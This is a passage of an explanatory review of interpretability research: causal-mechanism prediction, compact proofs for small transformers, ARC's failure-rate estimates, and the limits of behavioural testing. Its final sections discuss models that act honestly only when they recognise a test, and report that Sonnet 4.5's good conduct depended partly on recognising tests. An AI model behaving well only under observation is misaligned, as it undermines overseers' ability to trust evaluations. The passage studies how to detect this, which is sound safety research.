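Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the variables that normally cause the right answer are present in the model's activations. The other predicts correctness from the values of those variables. Both worked well on familiar inputs, and on out-of-distribution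 inputs they beat methods that ignored the causal role of the features they used.

That is to be expected if a model often keeps using the same variables when its inputs change, while incidental correlations break. It suggests that knowing which variables matter and where they are is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to know the rest of the mechanism. A theory can predict failures without specifying any mechanism, as Feder and Urbanke's Bayesian account did for scrambled symbols. A wrong mechanism can also be worse than none, as the circuits pruned from sparse models were on same-gender sentences.

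Mechanistic findings have also helped people build and control models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions that the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in an alternative to the transformer, and that causal abstraction improved steering. These examples count against AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which claims that years of mechanistic research have produced no insight into AI behaviour. But reliable predictions are still rare. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures to generalise is a significant challenge for current methods.

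### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Some purposes require a guarantee that covers every input, not just a good forecast. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations to obtain such guarantees in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy without using an explanation of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each number added to the list multiplies the possible inputs by 64.

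Each model has a single attention head and no neuron layers. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the two largest numbers are 31 and 30 and the others are much smaller, 31 gets about 77% of the attention and its score rises the most.

Gross and colleagues turned parts of this explanation into shorter proofs. Because the head's output is a weighted average over the four positions, it is enough to check simpler lists with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the simpler lists that one can make from a given list while keeping its largest and last numbers, it is also right on that list. The shortest proofs also use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. These are typical results, averaged over the 151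 models:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the model's internals | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Simpler lists | how the head combines positions | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Shorter still | also what determines attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The simpler lists reduce the work by a factor of about four million and lower the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The last proof reduces the work by another factor of 16, but its guarantee is much weaker because its description of attention is only approximately true.

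These guarantees hold even if the explanation is false. A program checks the model's weights and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a bad explanation makes the guarantee weaker, not wrong. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length that treat attention as depending only on a number's size. The guarantees tended to be stronger for models where this was closer to the truth. Accuracy about the mechanism therefore helps in compact proofs, even though they prove claims only about outputs.

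A proof doesn't require the mechanism to be unique, however. A network with two redundant routes might allow a short proof based on either. A true explanation can also give a weak guarantee if it leaves small errors. Suppose a description is off by 1 in each of ten places. If the signs are random, the errors typically add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can show that they partly cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

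Later work extended the method to networks with neuron layers. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier accounts of modular addition had left the neurons unexplained or had described what they compute by running every input, which compresses nothing. The paper treats the neurons as thin strips under a curve, whose areas add up to the cosine that the algorithm needs. The sum approaches the exact area as the number of strips grows, and one can bound the remaining error without trying every pair of numbers. Wu and colleagues also attempted proofs of this kind for the card-shuffling networks. Even the failed proofs led them to gaps in their explanation that they had not noticed.

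Guarantees about a substitute can be less informative. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a substitute's output can be from the output it imitates, for every input in a region that contains all combinations of synonyms. By retraining one substitute for GPT-2, they lowered this limit by about 90%. They call this verifying "mechanism equivalence", but their definition compares only outputs, so a substitute that takes different steps could satisfy it. Even after retraining, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that no change of wording in the region would displace them.

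### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now mostly studies estimates instead of worst-case proofs. ARC's *AlgZoo* proposes that explaining a trained model means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its structure, without running it on a sample of inputs. An estimate can rest on the assumption that unrelated errors partly cancel, so it can avoid the problem with the ten errors.

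ARC's smallest example model has ten parameters and picks the position of the smaller of two numbers. From the weights, ARC worked out that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. Getting an equally precise figure by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. ARC also more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, but doesn't understand one with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

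ARC did make some progress on the trained model. A few of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far, with one position left out. That suggested an algorithm, because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC then built a model by hand that uses 22 hidden neurons to compute the maximum with each of the ten positions left out, and this model was right 99% of the time. But most neurons in the trained model match nothing in the handmade one. The handmade model is thus a how-possibly explanation, and it is a poor guide to the trained model's mistakes, since it is wrong about 1% of the time and the trained model is wrong almost 5% of the time.

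In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described it as surprisingly difficult, for models of this size, to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. The long-term reason to try is that sampling is nearly useless for very rare failures. A million test runs will most likely miss a failure that happens once in a billion runs. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan also includes an optional tool for judging whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

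### Reasons for good behaviour

Some safety claims are only about outputs. One can estimate how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests by sampling real ones and counting the refusals, without knowing how the model decides.

The claim that a model reasons instead of recalling answers is partly about its outputs, so new problems can refute pure memorisation, just as 150 + 7 rules out the lookup table. But success on new problems doesn't show which steps the model took. A model might compute an answer one way and then write out a plausible calculation it didn't use. Research on cross-layer transcoders has cited this as a reason to study intermediate steps, because a tool that skips them can't show whether written reasoning reflects the real computation. To test that, researchers have to change a step, in the text or in the activations, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

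Output match is weakest when the question is whether a model is honest or only behaves well strategically. Suppose one model tells the truth whether or not it is being tested, and another does so only when it detects signs of a test. Both would pass every test that the second model recognises, so adding more such tests would not distinguish them. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for roughly this reason. Barez and colleagues conclude that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust against a model that only appears aligned.

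These two models differ on inputs that the second doesn't recognise as tests, so the difference would still be important by Drori's standard. The standard is harder to apply to a strategic model that never gets an opportunity to misbehave, because its outputs would match an honest model's on every input it receives. But developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and use them to help train successors. Such changes could make the two models behave differently, just as editing the carry distinguishes column addition from counting. Predicting what an altered model will do therefore depends on why the original behaved as it did.

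Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, makes this the first argument of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the pragmatic programme. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields little information, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes many wrong assumptions. He also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* goes further, expressing the hope that full understanding could guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly. Such a guarantee is a long way off, since even a 432-parameter model remains unexplained.

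*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a middle way in which an AI assistant learns to do the interpreting. In the version built so far, one part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. As with the attention patterns in the bracket task, a concept could help predict the behaviour without causing it. The paper also suggests training assistants to predict the results of interventions, and accurate predictions there would be better evidence that the assistants had learned something about the mechanism.

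A commenter on Gao's essay argued that being certain of any answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes it wrong, and that no person could hold that much detail in mind. This is a serious problem for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden motive, but much less of one for claims that something is present. Lindsey's team needed only one vector to obtain evidence that Sonnet 4.5's good conduct depended partly on recognising tests. If the rate of misbehaviour had stayed at 0% after they subtracted the vector, they could not have concluded that the model was honest, because it might have recognised the tests in a way that the vector did not affect.
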